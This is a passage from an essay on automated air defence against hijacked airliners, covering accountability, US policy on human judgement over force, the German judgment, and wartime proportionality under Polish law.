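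Automation could also make it easier to establish what happened, because a well-designed system would record what its sensors detected and which rule it applied. By contrast, the 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of the call in which Bush is supposed to have given Cheney authority to shoot. But even a complete record would not identify the person who should answer for the system's decision. American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not define how much is appropriate, so it does not clearly exclude a system that the president has authorised beforehand.

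The German judgment does not settle the question for wartime, and commanders already use air defences with automatic modes. If the enemy used a hijacked airliner as a weapon, a commander would have to judge whether the passengers' deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A machine could estimate how many people were on board, but there is no agreed scale for comparing their deaths with the value of stopping the attack. The commander could reduce the danger by excluding civil air routes from the automatic mode, or by requiring a human decision for anything the size of an airliner. A Polish commander would have a stronger reason to do so, because Poland's constitution protects life and dignity even under martial law.
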